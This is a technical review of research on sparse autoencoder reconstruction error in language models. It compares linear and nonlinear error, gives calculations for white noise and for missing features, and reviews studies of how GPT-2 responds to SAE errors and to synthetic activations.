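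Both FVUs also depend on the variance in their denominators. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models in which a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. Because of these values, a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, which lowers the overall FVU. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

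In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, less than 0.3% of the error lay along the dominant direction. If that is typical, excluding this direction would raise total FVU and nonlinear FVU by the same factor, leaving the linear share of the error unchanged. Linear shares are therefore easier to compare between models than FVUs are.

Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction held 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B's activations. Its share must have been smaller in the activations Engels and colleagues used. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had an FVU of 0.31, which is as large as all the variance that a 70% share would leave, so the SAE would have done no better outside the dominant direction than always outputting the mean. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens, which probably reduced the share. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position alone cut it from 97%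 to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Later SAEs have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, FVU outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported figure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their field survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that published figures for SAE "dark matter" (the unexplained part) have different denominators and are not interchangeable.

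### Are the two parts different in kind?

If the linear error consists of features the SAE has not yet learned and the nonlinear error does not, a second SAE should reconstruct the linear error well and the nonlinear error badly. Engels and colleagues tested this on one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents, an L0 near 60, and linear and nonlinear errors of similar size. They trained a separate SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error.

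They also compared how easy the new latents were to interpret. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and used only that description to predict whether the latent would fire on other text. Across 1,000 random latents from each SAE, the latents trained on the linear error scored about five percentage points higher, whether the test examples activated them weakly or strongly.

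Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The second SAE explained 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, which is a lot for an error that supposedly contains few features. The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed that high explained variance doesn't prove that the latents are real features. The comparison also uses only one original SAE. It shows that the two parts of the error differ somewhat, but not whether they have different origins.

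The norm test separates the two parts of the error more clearly. Across the SAEs, x predicted the squared length of the linear error considerably better than that of the nonlinear error, as one would expect if the nonlinear error contains a smaller proportion of missing features. But this evidence is less independent than it looks, because the regression has already taken everything x predicts linearly out of the nonlinear error.

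Replacing an activation with its reconstruction makes the language model worse at predicting the next token. Engels and colleagues then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of the lost performance recovered. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error. The nonlinear error thus contains information that the model uses, even though a wider SAE does little to capture it.

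### Shrinkage, weak encoders and neighbouring layers

Shrinkage does not fully explain the linear error. Older SAEs systematically produce reconstructions that are too short, and Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. A linear map could predict this part of the error by scaling x. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and x would be close to 1, and Engels and colleagues found about 0.5.

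The missing 10% could come from error that rescaling can't fix, rather than from shrinkage. If no rescaling could improve a reconstruction, it is on average perpendicular to its error, so their squared lengths add up to that of the activation. If the error accounts for 19% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is 10% shorter than the activation, because √0.81 = 0.9. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, measured shrinkage directly by looking for the factor that best rescales each SAE's output. For Gemma Scope SAEs the factor was close to 1, so there was almost no shrinkage to correct.

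Engels and colleagues tested whether the encoder's amortisation gap causes the nonlinear error. They kept the dictionaries of the Gemma Scope SAEs but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower method that builds up a code for each activation step by step. It used as many latents as the original encoder had. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but nonlinear FVU hardly changed.

This result counts against a simple version of their hypothesis. If the nonlinear error came mainly from the SAE assigning the wrong activations to features it had learned, a better encoder should have reduced it. Wrong dictionary directions remain a possible cause, since gradient pursuit can't change them. Gradient pursuit is also a greedy method that makes its own mistakes, so the test doesn't entirely rule out the encoder as a cause.

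They had a little more success with other parts of the network. An activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and what the attention and MLP blocks add to it. They ran SAEs on these earlier components and used the SAEs' outputs to predict the error at layer 20. The outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

The layer 20 SAE's own output did far better, predicting 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues caution that this may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that output. Rearranging the definition shows how far the problem goes:

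x̂ = (x − Bx) − nonlinear error

Least squares chooses B so that the nonlinear error is uncorrelated with x, and hence with x − Bx. Since x̂ equals x − Bx minus the nonlinear error, it is correlated with that error only because it contains it. A regression from x̂ must therefore recover some of the nonlinear error, and the share it recovers depends only on how large that error is relative to the rest of x̂ in each direction.

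For pooled variance, that share is at least the variance of the nonlinear error divided by the variance of x̂. Based on the fitted curves, this minimum is about 0.12/0.69, or 18%, at 16,384 latents if the total error is uncorrelated with x̂. The minimum is higher when the nonlinear error lies mostly in directions where x̂ varies little. The 50% therefore reflects the relative size of the nonlinear error, and does not show that x̂ contains separate information about what causes that error.

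### Newer autoencoders

The percentages from Engels and colleagues describe SAEs released in 2024. The closest thing to a replication is a study of medical text by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of clinical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs.

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the error norm test, the error vector test and the nonlinear FVU calculation on the 9B model, for SAEs with between 16,384 and about a million latents. The medical SAEs' errors were less predictable on both tests. The researchers conclude that these SAEs had learned the linear features that matter in medicine, and that the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear.

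The first half of that conclusion is plausible, because an SAE trained only on clinical text can use more of its latents for clinical features. The second half doesn't fit their numbers as well. They report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, and they define it, as Engels and colleagues do, relative to the variance of the activations. Taken literally, this means that the medical SAEs left more nonlinear error, not just a larger share of it. Specialising may therefore have removed linear error while adding some nonlinear error. Either way, both sets of SAEs used the same language model and layer, so the predictable share of the error can't be a fixed property of the model's activations and must also depend on the SAE's training data.

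### What else is in the residual

Engels and colleagues suggested that some subspaces may be hard to code sparsely, and that an SAE might do better with a small dense channel beside it. Deng, Jin and colleagues built such a channel for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. Their channel uses a linear map to compress the activation to 24 numbers, then reconstructs part of the activation from them. The SAE reconstructs the rest. Adding the channel removed up to 84% of the dense latents (those that fire on a large share of tokens) and made concepts easier to detect from a few latents.

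Removing the dense part raised the model's next-token loss 7.5-fold. Removing the 24 directions in which the activations vary most, which span nearly the same space, raised it only 2.8-fold. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect a real dense subspace of the activations and are not an accident of training.

These results support putting a dense part into synthetic generators, but they don't show what the SAE error consists of. The part that Deng and colleagues isolated lies in the directions of greatest variance, which training strongly pushes ordinary SAEs to reconstruct. SAEs represent this part inefficiently, spreading it over many latents, rather than leaving it out. The dense component in the error model of Engels and colleagues is still a proposal, and Shi and colleagues describe it as one.

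Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, looked for specific information in the error by studying how Gemma 2 2B selects singular or plural verbs after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". They replaced the SAE errors at the last word with their averages, in all but the last two layers. The preference for the correct verb fell to 13% of its normal strength on their scale. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to around 80%. The errors in earlier layers had evidently contained something needed to compute those latents.

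The errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or half-finished features that the model builds up over several layers. The second explanation would account for why a dozen SAEs in successive layers all failed to capture something as common as verb agreement. The experiments did not separate the linear error from the nonlinear error, so they don't show which of the two the effect came from.

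They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect concepts such as the truth of a statement. At first, probes on the SAE error did better than probes on the whole activation. The advantage disappeared when they trained the probes by logistic regression instead of AdamW, a general-purpose optimiser whose settings they had not tuned. The second result is more believable, because the SAE error is computed from the activation and so can't contain information that the activation lacks.

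However, the error can hold more of some kinds of information than the reconstruction does. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested whether a detector can tell which documents a language model saw during fine-tuning. Detectors trained on SAE reconstructions lost some of this ability, and detectors trained on the errors recovered much of it. The errors gave better detection than the reconstructions in ten combinations of model and SAE. Differences in vector length, text length and word counts did not explain the result, and neither did chance, which the study checked by shuffling the labels.

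Memorised documents may be an example of what SAEs are bound to miss, because a pattern that belongs to one document occurs too rarely to be worth a latent. The pattern stays in the error, where it can still be detected. Dorrell's mismatch between web-trained SAEs and computer code appeared in SAEs of several sizes. Features that are rare in the training text can therefore remain in the error of even a large SAE, and they would look like noise if one measured only the error's size.

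## Can white noise produce the same predictability?

White noise alone can reproduce the scores that real SAE errors get on the error vector test, but not their scores on the error norm test. Both results follow from a calculation for an ideal SAE. Suppose an activation is x = s + ε, where s is the sparse sum of features and ε is white noise with variance σ² in each of d directions. The ideal SAE recovers s exactly and none of ε, so its error is ε.

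### The error vector test

The regression can have an R² above 0 even though the noise is independent of the signal, because it predicts the noise from x, and x contains the noise. It recovers the noise exactly in directions where the signal doesn't vary, since any variation in x there is noise, but recovers little of it where the signal is strong and noise is a small part of the variation.

Let λᵢ be the variance of the signal along its i-th principal direction. (Principal directions are perpendicular, and the signal's components along them are uncorrelated.) Along this direction x has variance λᵢ + σ², the noise has variance σ², and the covariance between them is σ². R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, or σ²/(λᵢ + σ²). Averaging over all directions gives

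R² = (1/d) Σ σ²/(λᵢ + σ²)

The published scores average over the model's own coordinates instead of over principal directions. For white noise the two averages are equal, because the noise has the same variance in every coordinate.

For example, if d = 1,000, σ² = 1 and the total signal variance is 10,000, the noise has a total variance of 1,000. The FVU is then 1,000/11,000, or 9.1%, however the signal is spread.

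| Spread of the signal | R² on the error vector test | Nonlinear FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000 directions | 0.09 | 8.3% |
| 70% in one direction, the rest evenly over the other 999 | 0.25 | 6.8% |
| Evenly over 200 directions, none in the other 800 | 0.80 | 1.8% |

In the first row, the signal has variance 10 in every direction, so every direction has an R² of 1/11. In the last row, the 200 directions that contain signal have an R² of 1/51, and the other 800 have an R² of 1.

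For a given amount of signal and noise, R² equals the FVU when the signal is spread evenly, and any unevenness raises it. The middle row uses the 70% share that Delisle and Tan measured for the dominant direction in Gemma 2 9B. This share depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was over 90% at two earlier layers and 11% at the last.

Linear predictability of the error vector doesn't rule out white noise. The curves that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B imply that an SAE with 16,384 latents has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.31 and an R² of about 0.61 for predicting the error vector. White noise would give the same figures if the signal were spread evenly over a little under half of the dimensions.

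White noise can't explain several SAEs at once, however. For the SAE with about a million latents, the same curves imply an FVU of 0.22. If white noise were the whole error for both SAEs, it would have to make up 31% of the variance for one and 22% for the other, although both receive the same activations. At least the part of the error that the wider SAE removes must be something other than white noise.

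If the signal is spread evenly, the regression predicts white noise by multiplying x by a constant, so the prediction has a cosine similarity of 1 with x. Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. White noise can produce that value only if the signal is spread unevenly.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The last column of the table gives the share of the noise that the regression can't predict, which counts as nonlinear error. For identical noise, this share is 91% when the signal is spread evenly and 20% when the signal occupies 200 directions.

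In its summary of the work, IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics research, describes the linear error as features the SAE hasn't found yet and lists Gaussian noise among the possible contents of the nonlinear error. A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors* took the linear part to contain unlearned features and the nonlinear part to be error introduced by the SAE. White noise in the activations fits neither of these common readings, because it normally contributes to both parts. Any noise in the linear part also remains there however many latents the SAE has.

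Engels and colleagues checked the split with a simulation. They treated reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents as activations, so the features in them were known. They passed these through the SAE again with some latents masked, and added Gaussian noise to either the input or the output. They then estimated a dense component (linear error that would remain in a very wide SAE) and an introduced component (the nonlinear error) from the results.

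Across noise levels, input noise had a correlation of 0.98 with the estimated dense component and 0.14 with the estimated introduced component. For output noise, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.90. The output result is expected, because noise added after the SAE is not in x and no regression on x can predict it. The input result agrees with the formula if the reconstructions vary mostly in a limited number of directions. The correlations show that each estimate rises and falls with one kind of noise, but not how much of that noise it captures. Engels and colleagues note that some input noise may end up in the nonlinear error.

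In a second simulation, the researchers built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once, and left out some of the features to imitate an incomplete SAE. They expected the nonlinear error to follow a straight line as they removed more features, but even without noise it rose and then fell. They suggested that random directions lack some structure that real SAE latents have.

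The formula for white noise gives a more specific explanation, because it also applies to missing features. With so many overlapping features, the missing ones are spread over the same directions as the rest, so they affect a linear regression as white noise would. If the missing features hold a share m of the variance, and both they and the learned features are spread evenly, then R² is m and the nonlinear FVU is m(1 − m). The nonlinear FVU is zero when no features or all features are missing, and reaches 25% when the missing features hold half the variance. Missing features can therefore create nonlinear error even when there is no noise and the SAE makes no mistakes on the features it has learned.

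### The error norm test

The error norm test predicts ‖ε‖² from a·x plus a constant, which works only if ‖ε‖² is correlated with x. With Gaussian noise, ‖ε‖² is uncorrelated with the signal part of x because the noise is independent of the signal. It is also uncorrelated with the noise part, because ε and −ε are equally likely and have the same squared length, so their contributions to the covariance cancel. The R² is therefore 0, whereas Engels and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.95 in middle layers.

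Any noise that is symmetric around zero and independent of the signal, white or not, scores 0 on the norm test. For example, suppose the total noise variance of 1,000 were confined to ten directions, with the signal still spread evenly over all 1,000 directions. The R² on the error vector test, pooled over coordinates, would rise from 0.09 to 0.91, but the norm test would still give 0.

The dense part that Deng and colleagues isolated is low-rank in this way, but "noise" may be a misleading name for it. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of an SAE's dense latents and trained a new SAE, few new dense latents appeared. Some of the original dense latents tracked a token's position in the text or its part of speech. Such a component is not random, and it need not be symmetric or independent of the sparse features.

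Even when the score is 0, x can contain information about the size of the noise. In the example with 800 signal-free directions, x reveals the noise in each direction, and adding up the squares would predict 80% of the variance of ‖ε‖², but a linear probe can't compute squares. There is also little variation to predict, since ‖ε‖² averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 45.

The argument fails for two kinds of noise. The first is skewed noise. If each coordinate follows an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, R² can reach 0.5 where there is no signal. The second is noise combined with a constant error m that the SAE leaves on every activation. The squared length then includes the term 2m·ε, which is linear in the noise. Reaching an R² of 0.7 this way would require m to be longer than the typical noise vector, which seems unlikely because the SAE has a bias that can remove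 a constant error.

A constant could matter much more for the finding that a linear function of x predicts its squared length, ‖x‖², almost perfectly, which Engels and colleagues took as support for sparse linear features. If the activations have a large mean μ, most of the variation in ‖x‖² comes from 2μ·(x − μ), which is linear in x whatever the activations consist of. If the mean were 50 times as long as the spread around it, as in one of the generators described earlier, white noise with no features would give an R² above 0.999.

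### Why missing features pass the norm test

Engels and colleagues attribute the high scores to features the SAE has not learned. If these features have perpendicular unit directions yᵢ and activations wᵢ, the squared length of the error is Σ wᵢ². A probe pointing along Σ bᵢyᵢ returns Σ bᵢwᵢ, so the test score depends on how closely bᵢwᵢ approximates wᵢ².

In the Bernoulli case, a weight is either 0 or a fixed value s, as in the earlier example with weights of 3 and 2. The match is then exact, with a correlation of 1, because w² equals s·w.

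The correlation of 0.90 given earlier for Poisson weights, which are whole numbers from 0 upwards, can be checked by hand. At a rate of 1, the averages of w, w², w³ and w⁴ are 1, 2, 5 and 15. The covariance of w² and w is 5 − 2×1 = 3, the variance of w is 1, and the variance of w² is 15 − 2² = 11, so the correlation is 3/√11, or 0.90. The misprinted 0.73 would mean an R² of about 0.54 instead of 0.82, so the correction strengthens the argument of Engels and colleagues.

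A Poisson rate of 1 is also an unfavourable choice, because such a feature is active 63% of the time. The R² is 0.98 at a rate of 0.01 and at least 0.80 at every rate. It is 0.75 for rare features whose weights when active follow an exponential distribution, which has a wide spread. It would be 0.99 for a typical feature in SynthSAEBench, which has a mean weight of 4 to 5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. Missing features of these kinds would thus produce scores close to the measured ones.

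There is some direct evidence that probes work this way. Engels and colleagues fitted a probe to the reconstructions of an SAE with about 131,000 latents, after removing the constant term. If the argument is right, the probe's dot product with each latent's direction should be close to that latent's average activation, and it was close after smoothing.

But some missing features would fail the test. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that form a curved shape such as a circle, which need more than one direction. Suppose an SAE has missed a circular feature whose points all lie at distance 1 from the centre and are equally common. The squared length of the error is 1 whenever the feature is active, but the points average to zero, so no linear probe can detect that the feature is active. The norm test gives 0, while the error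 vector test gives 1 if nothing else varies in the plane of the circle. A one-dimensional feature with positive and negative weights in equal measure behaves the same way.

Superposition is a more serious problem for the argument. Engels and colleagues expect the argument to hold approximately if features are nearly perpendicular and rarely active together, but this is not enough when there are many features. The probe is a sum of all the missing directions, so when one feature fires, the probe also picks up that feature's small overlap with every other missing direction. These overlaps add up even if the other features are inactive. For N independent, equally common and equally strong features with random directions in d dimensions, where N is larger than d, R² falls to about d/N. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.05.

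Missing features can still explain the measured scores if they are so unequal that relatively few account for most of the variation in error size. Synthetic data could show whether this happens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses a "perfect oracle" on SynthSAEBench. The oracle's dictionary consists of the first 4,096 true features, and its encoder returns their exact weights, so its error comes entirely from the other 12,288 features. Running the norm test on this oracle would measure how well the argument holds under superposition, with features that differ in frequency.

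### Noise that depends on the signal

Noise can also pass the norm test if it is stronger when certain features are active. One example has 1,000 perpendicular features in 1,000 dimensions, each active on 2% of tokens with a weight of 1. It adds the jittered feature directions that Conjecture suggested, with noise that has a tenth of the signal's energy.

An activation with more active features now contains more noise, and the number of active features is a linear function of the signal. The R² on the norm test is 0.87, within the measured range. On the error vector test it is 0.09, the same as for white noise of constant size and equal variance, because that test depends only on the average covariance. A high R² on the norm test therefore can't show that an error consists of missing features.

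If every feature has equal jitter, the amount of noise is proportional to the signal's squared length, so the length of the activation should predict the size of the error very well. Engels and colleagues found that length predicted it much less accurately than the full activation did in most layers, which counts against equal jitter. Noise that accompanies only some features would fit this result better. The comparison is not decisive, because in some models a few very large coordinates determine most of an activation's length and could hide how length relates to the other features.

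### Mixed errors and imperfect recovery

The norm test rules out white noise as the whole error, but white noise could still make up much of it. Suppose an SAE working in 1,000 dimensions recovers the signal perfectly in 800 directions, each with a signal variance of 0.1. In each of the other 200 directions, it misses one feature, which is active on 5% of tokens with a weight of 1. Every direction also has white noise with variance 0.01. The missing features and the noise then each account for half of the average squared error.

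The R² is 0.81 on the norm test and 0.63 on the error vector test (pooled over coordinates), and the total FVU is about 0.20. These values are close to those for real SAEs, even though half the error is white noise. The missing features make the size of the error vary from token to token, while the noise adds nearly the same squared length for every token. The size of the linear error in this example is much easier to predict than the size of the nonlinear error, as Engels and colleagues found for real SAEs.

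All of this assumes that the SAE perfectly recovers the sparse part, or at least the part it has learned. Real SAEs don't do this even on clean data. On SynthSAEBench, which has no added noise, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the best SAEs detected true features with an F1 of about 0.88. Their logistic regression probes, trained with the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also explain that an SAE with too few latents can lower its squared error by mixing several true features into one latent.

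Some imperfections in an SAE have little effect on how predictable its error is. An SAE that computes its latents' weights from a noisy activation reproduces the noise that lies along its active latents, so the error doesn't contain that noise. With about 20 of 1,000 perpendicular latents active, this raises the R² on the norm test only from 0 to about 0.01.

Systematic mistakes can have a much larger effect. In the example with 1,000 perpendicular features that are active on 2% of tokens, suppose the white noise now has constant size and a tenth of the signal's energy. If the SAE recovers only 75% of every active weight, R² is 0.68 on the error vector test and 0.76 on the norm test. Both figures are within the measured ranges, even though no features are missing and the noise is white. This shrinkage is unlikely to explain the predictability in Gemma Scope, where O'Neill, Jayasekara and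 Kirkby found almost none, but other encoder mistakes that occur whenever a feature is active could also make the size of the error predictable.

### Expected results for each kind of error

The calculated values below assume that the SAE makes no mistakes on the features it has learned, except in the row on shrinkage. They also assume unlimited data and features that activate independently. In the row on overlapping features, m is the missing features' share of the variance, N is the total number of features and d is the number of dimensions.

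| Content of the error | R², error vector test | R², error norm test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise, signal spread evenly | 0.09 | 0 | Calculated |
| White Gaussian noise, signal in 200 of 1,000 directions | 0.80 | 0 | Calculated |
| Gaussian noise in 10 of 1,000 directions, signal spread evenly | 0.91 | 0 | Calculated |
| Signal-dependent noise from jittered feature directions | 0.09 | 0.87 | Calculated |
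| Gaussian noise added to the SAE's output | 0 | 0 | Calculated; a simulation by Engels and colleagues supports the vector result |
| Missing features, perpendicular and with non-negative weights | 1 | 0.75 to 1 in the cases above | Calculated |
| Missing features, many and overlapping at random | m | About d/N | Calculated; a simulation by Engels and colleagues supports the vector result |
| A missing circular feature | 1 | 0 | Calculated |
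| Half white noise, half missing features | 0.63 | 0.81 | Calculated |
| White noise plus 25% shrinkage | 0.68 | 0.76 | Calculated |
| Real SAE errors | 0.15 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.95 in middle layers | Measured by Engels and colleagues |

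## Does a language model respond to this error as it does to random noise?

SAE errors change a language model's predictions more than white noise of the same length does, at least in GPT-2 small. Wes Gurnee reported this in March 2024. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared the errors with a different kind of random noise, and much of the difference disappeared.

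### Replacing an activation with its reconstruction

Gurnee ran the model normally up to one layer, replaced every activation x there with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and let the remaining layers run. Gurnee then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement, which is 0 if the probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced x with a point the same distance away as x̂, but in a uniformly random direction. This amounts to adding white noise of a fixed length.

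The test covered two million tokens and used SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained, each with about 25,000 latents. At every layer, the reconstruction had a higher average KL than the random point, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.5, and raised the model's next-token loss two to four times as much.

For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there because an attention output is one layer's contribution, while the full activation carries the results of all earlier layers. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* similarly found that in Gemma 2 2B, removing the errors of full activations hurt verb agreement far more than removing those of attention and MLP outputs, though the study did not include random noise for comparison.

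A ratio of KL values is larger than the matching ratio of noise lengths, because KL grows faster than length. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) added white Gaussian noise at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Raising the noise's standard deviation 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2, raised the median KL about 500-fold, from 0.004 to 1.98. If KL grew as the square of the length, the rise would be 400-fold. If that relationship roughly holds, Gurnee's SAE errors raised KL as much as white noise 1.5 to 2.1 times their length would.

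Shrinkage did not explain the gap. When Gurnee kept an activation's direction and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's, KL was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length made the damage slightly worse. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) similarly reports that swapping the directions of two tokens' activations caused 219 times as much KL as swapping their lengths.

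Another possibility was that SAE errors on neighbouring tokens reinforce each other, while independent random errors tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation of only the 32nd token in each sequence. KL fell for every type of replacement, but at that token it was still more than twice as high for the reconstruction as for the random point.

Individual reconstructions varied widely around these averages. When Gurnee compared reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random points each, many did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but rare tokens were no worse than common ones.

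### Why equal lengths can do unequal damage

For a small change v in an activation, KL is approximately

KL ≈ ½ vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that gives the sensitivity of the model's predictions to each direction. If v is noise with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average KL is ½ trace(FΣ). The effect of white noise therefore depends only on the average sensitivity over all directions. Noise with the same total variance does more damage if it lies mainly in sensitive directions.

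Gurnee listed this as one possible explanation. Suppose the model's output depends equally on some directions and not at all on the rest, and SAE errors lie entirely in the directions that matter. A KL ratio of 2.2 would then mean that about 350 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions matter, and a ratio of 4.5 would mean about 170.

The experiment is also evidence that SAE error isn't all white noise. If it were, as in the ideal SAE considered earlier, replacing x with x̂ should do about as much damage as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from x, or less if the noise was hindering the model.

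White noise could still be a large part of the error. The ratio would be 2.2 if white noise made up half of the error's squared length and the other half did 3.4 times as much damage as white noise per unit of squared length. This agrees with the earlier finding that an error can be half white noise and still give realistic scores on both regression tests.

### A random direction that resembles the activations

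The alternative baseline builds on work by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*. They took an activation from GPT-2 small and moved it towards either another real activation or a random point drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving it towards a real activation changed the model's predictions sooner.

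Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from x to another activation x′ is x′ − x, so moving along it adds part of x′ and removes part of x. Directions that included this subtraction did more damage than those that did not. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two activations other than x. One version used two real activations, and the other used two random draws from the matched Gaussian. With x no longer subtracted, the two versions did almost the same damage. Heimersheim and Mendel's report now includes a note expressing less confidence in its result on directions.

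Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment with both new baselines. SAE reconstructions still did much more damage than white noise, but the new baselines generally came closer to the same level of damage. At layer 6, the average KL was nearly the same for SAE errors and the matched Gaussian noise, across SAEs with different L0. At other layers, how closely the two matched varied considerably.

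Engels and colleagues overstate this result when they say the effect disappears and credit both follow-up studies. Heimersheim and Mendel did not test SAE errors, and Lee and Heimersheim say the dependence on layer remains unexplained. Lee and Heimersheim's conclusion that the errors are "no longer pathologically high" fits layer 6 best.

The Gaussian version is coloured noise with no sparse features, and it doesn't depend on the token it is added to. At layer 6 it still does about as much damage as an SAE error of the same length, so the uneven spread of activations across directions is enough to explain the average gap at that layer.

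### Does the better baseline remove the worry?

This result removes one worry, that SAEs make errors in some unusually harmful direction. But the baseline is easier for an SAE to match, because noise that resembles real activations is quite harmful.

Suppose activations vary equally along 400 of 1,000 directions, and the model's output depends equally on 200 of those 400. White noise with a squared length of 1 puts 0.2 into the directions that matter. Noise of the same size with the activations' covariance puts 0.5 into them, which would give a KL ratio of 2.5, within Gurnee's range. If an SAE left out only variation the model doesn't use, its error would put 0 into them. An SAE whose error matches the covariance-matched noise is losing useful and useless variation in equal proportion.

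End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, do better. Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors of several SAEs to a range of lengths at layer 6, where two real activations are on average 82 apart. Errors from ordinary SAEs had effects close to those of the matched Gaussian noise. Errors from end-to-end SAEs did little damage up to a length of about 50, after which KL rose sharply. Large errors can therefore have small effects, but ordinary SAE training does not produce such errors.

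Among the ordinary SAEs, the sparser ones (those with a lower L0) made errors that did more damage at the same length. A single number for how harmful SAE error is would therefore be misleading even within one model and layer.

The comparison with the new baseline may also be biased against real errors. Replacing x with x̂ removes the features that the SAE has missed, whereas the baseline adds a random mixture. Lee and Heimersheim cite earlier work by Jack Lindsey in which removing a feature did much more damage than doubling it, although both move the activation the same distance. Real errors could therefore produce the same KL as the baseline even if the features they remove are less important.

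### Building activations out of latents

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from an SAE's latents and tested whether GPT-2 small responded to them as it does to real activations.

They took real activations at layer 1, moved each one towards a target in steps of 0.5, and measured how far the final layer's activation shifted. This shift typically grew slowly at first and then jumped. They recorded where it grew most steeply for 1,000 starting points and several kinds of target.

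The simplest synthetic target used randomly chosen latents with the same strengths as the latents active in the starting activation. A second kind replaced each active latent with one that fires about equally often. A third kind also imitated the geometry of the active latents. Its strongest latent had to fire about as often as the original strongest latent and have a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with it, which is the average between two real activations after subtracting the SAE's constant term. Each remaining latent had to have the same cosine similarity to the new strongest latent as the latent it replaced had to the original strongest one.

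Giglemiani and colleagues compared the results using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They calculated it once for movement in fixed steps and once for movement measured as a fraction of the distance to the target.

| Target | Average length at steepest rise | KS distance from real targets, fixed steps | KS distance, relative steps |
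|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 20.7 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Latents matched for frequency, strength and geometry | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Latents matched for frequency and strength | 24.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Random latents with real strengths | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian with real mean and covariance | 26.2 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

When measured in fixed steps, the synthetic targets came closer to real ones with each added statistic. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that an activation is not just a "bag of SAE latents". The last column gives weaker support for that conclusion. Much of the advantage of matching geometry came from targets being closer to the starting point, and after adjusting for distance, targets built from random latents did slightly better than the most elaborate ones. All of these directions also include the subtraction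 that Lee and Heimersheim identified as a problem, which may exaggerate the contrast with the Gaussian targets.

The matching was incomplete in other ways. Real activations had about 21 active latents, and the strongest accounted for about half of the total. Active latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 with each other, whereas independent random directions would average zero. The synthetic activations did not closely reproduce the distribution of these similarities, and Giglemiani and colleagues did not try to match which latents were active together.

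### Plateaus around real activations

A real activation usually sits on a plateau, a region where small changes have little effect on the model's output. Heimersheim and Mendel found that rotating a real activation by up to about 40 degrees in a random direction hardly changed the predictions. Random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations had no such plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied these plateaus as "stable regions" in *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (2024).

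Synthetic activations failed this test more clearly. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of activation towards a random one and measured how far it could go before the final layer's activation shifted by 20. Real activations could be moved the furthest. Synthetic activations with matched geometry could be moved only about as far as Gaussian points, and those matched only for frequency and strength could be moved the least.

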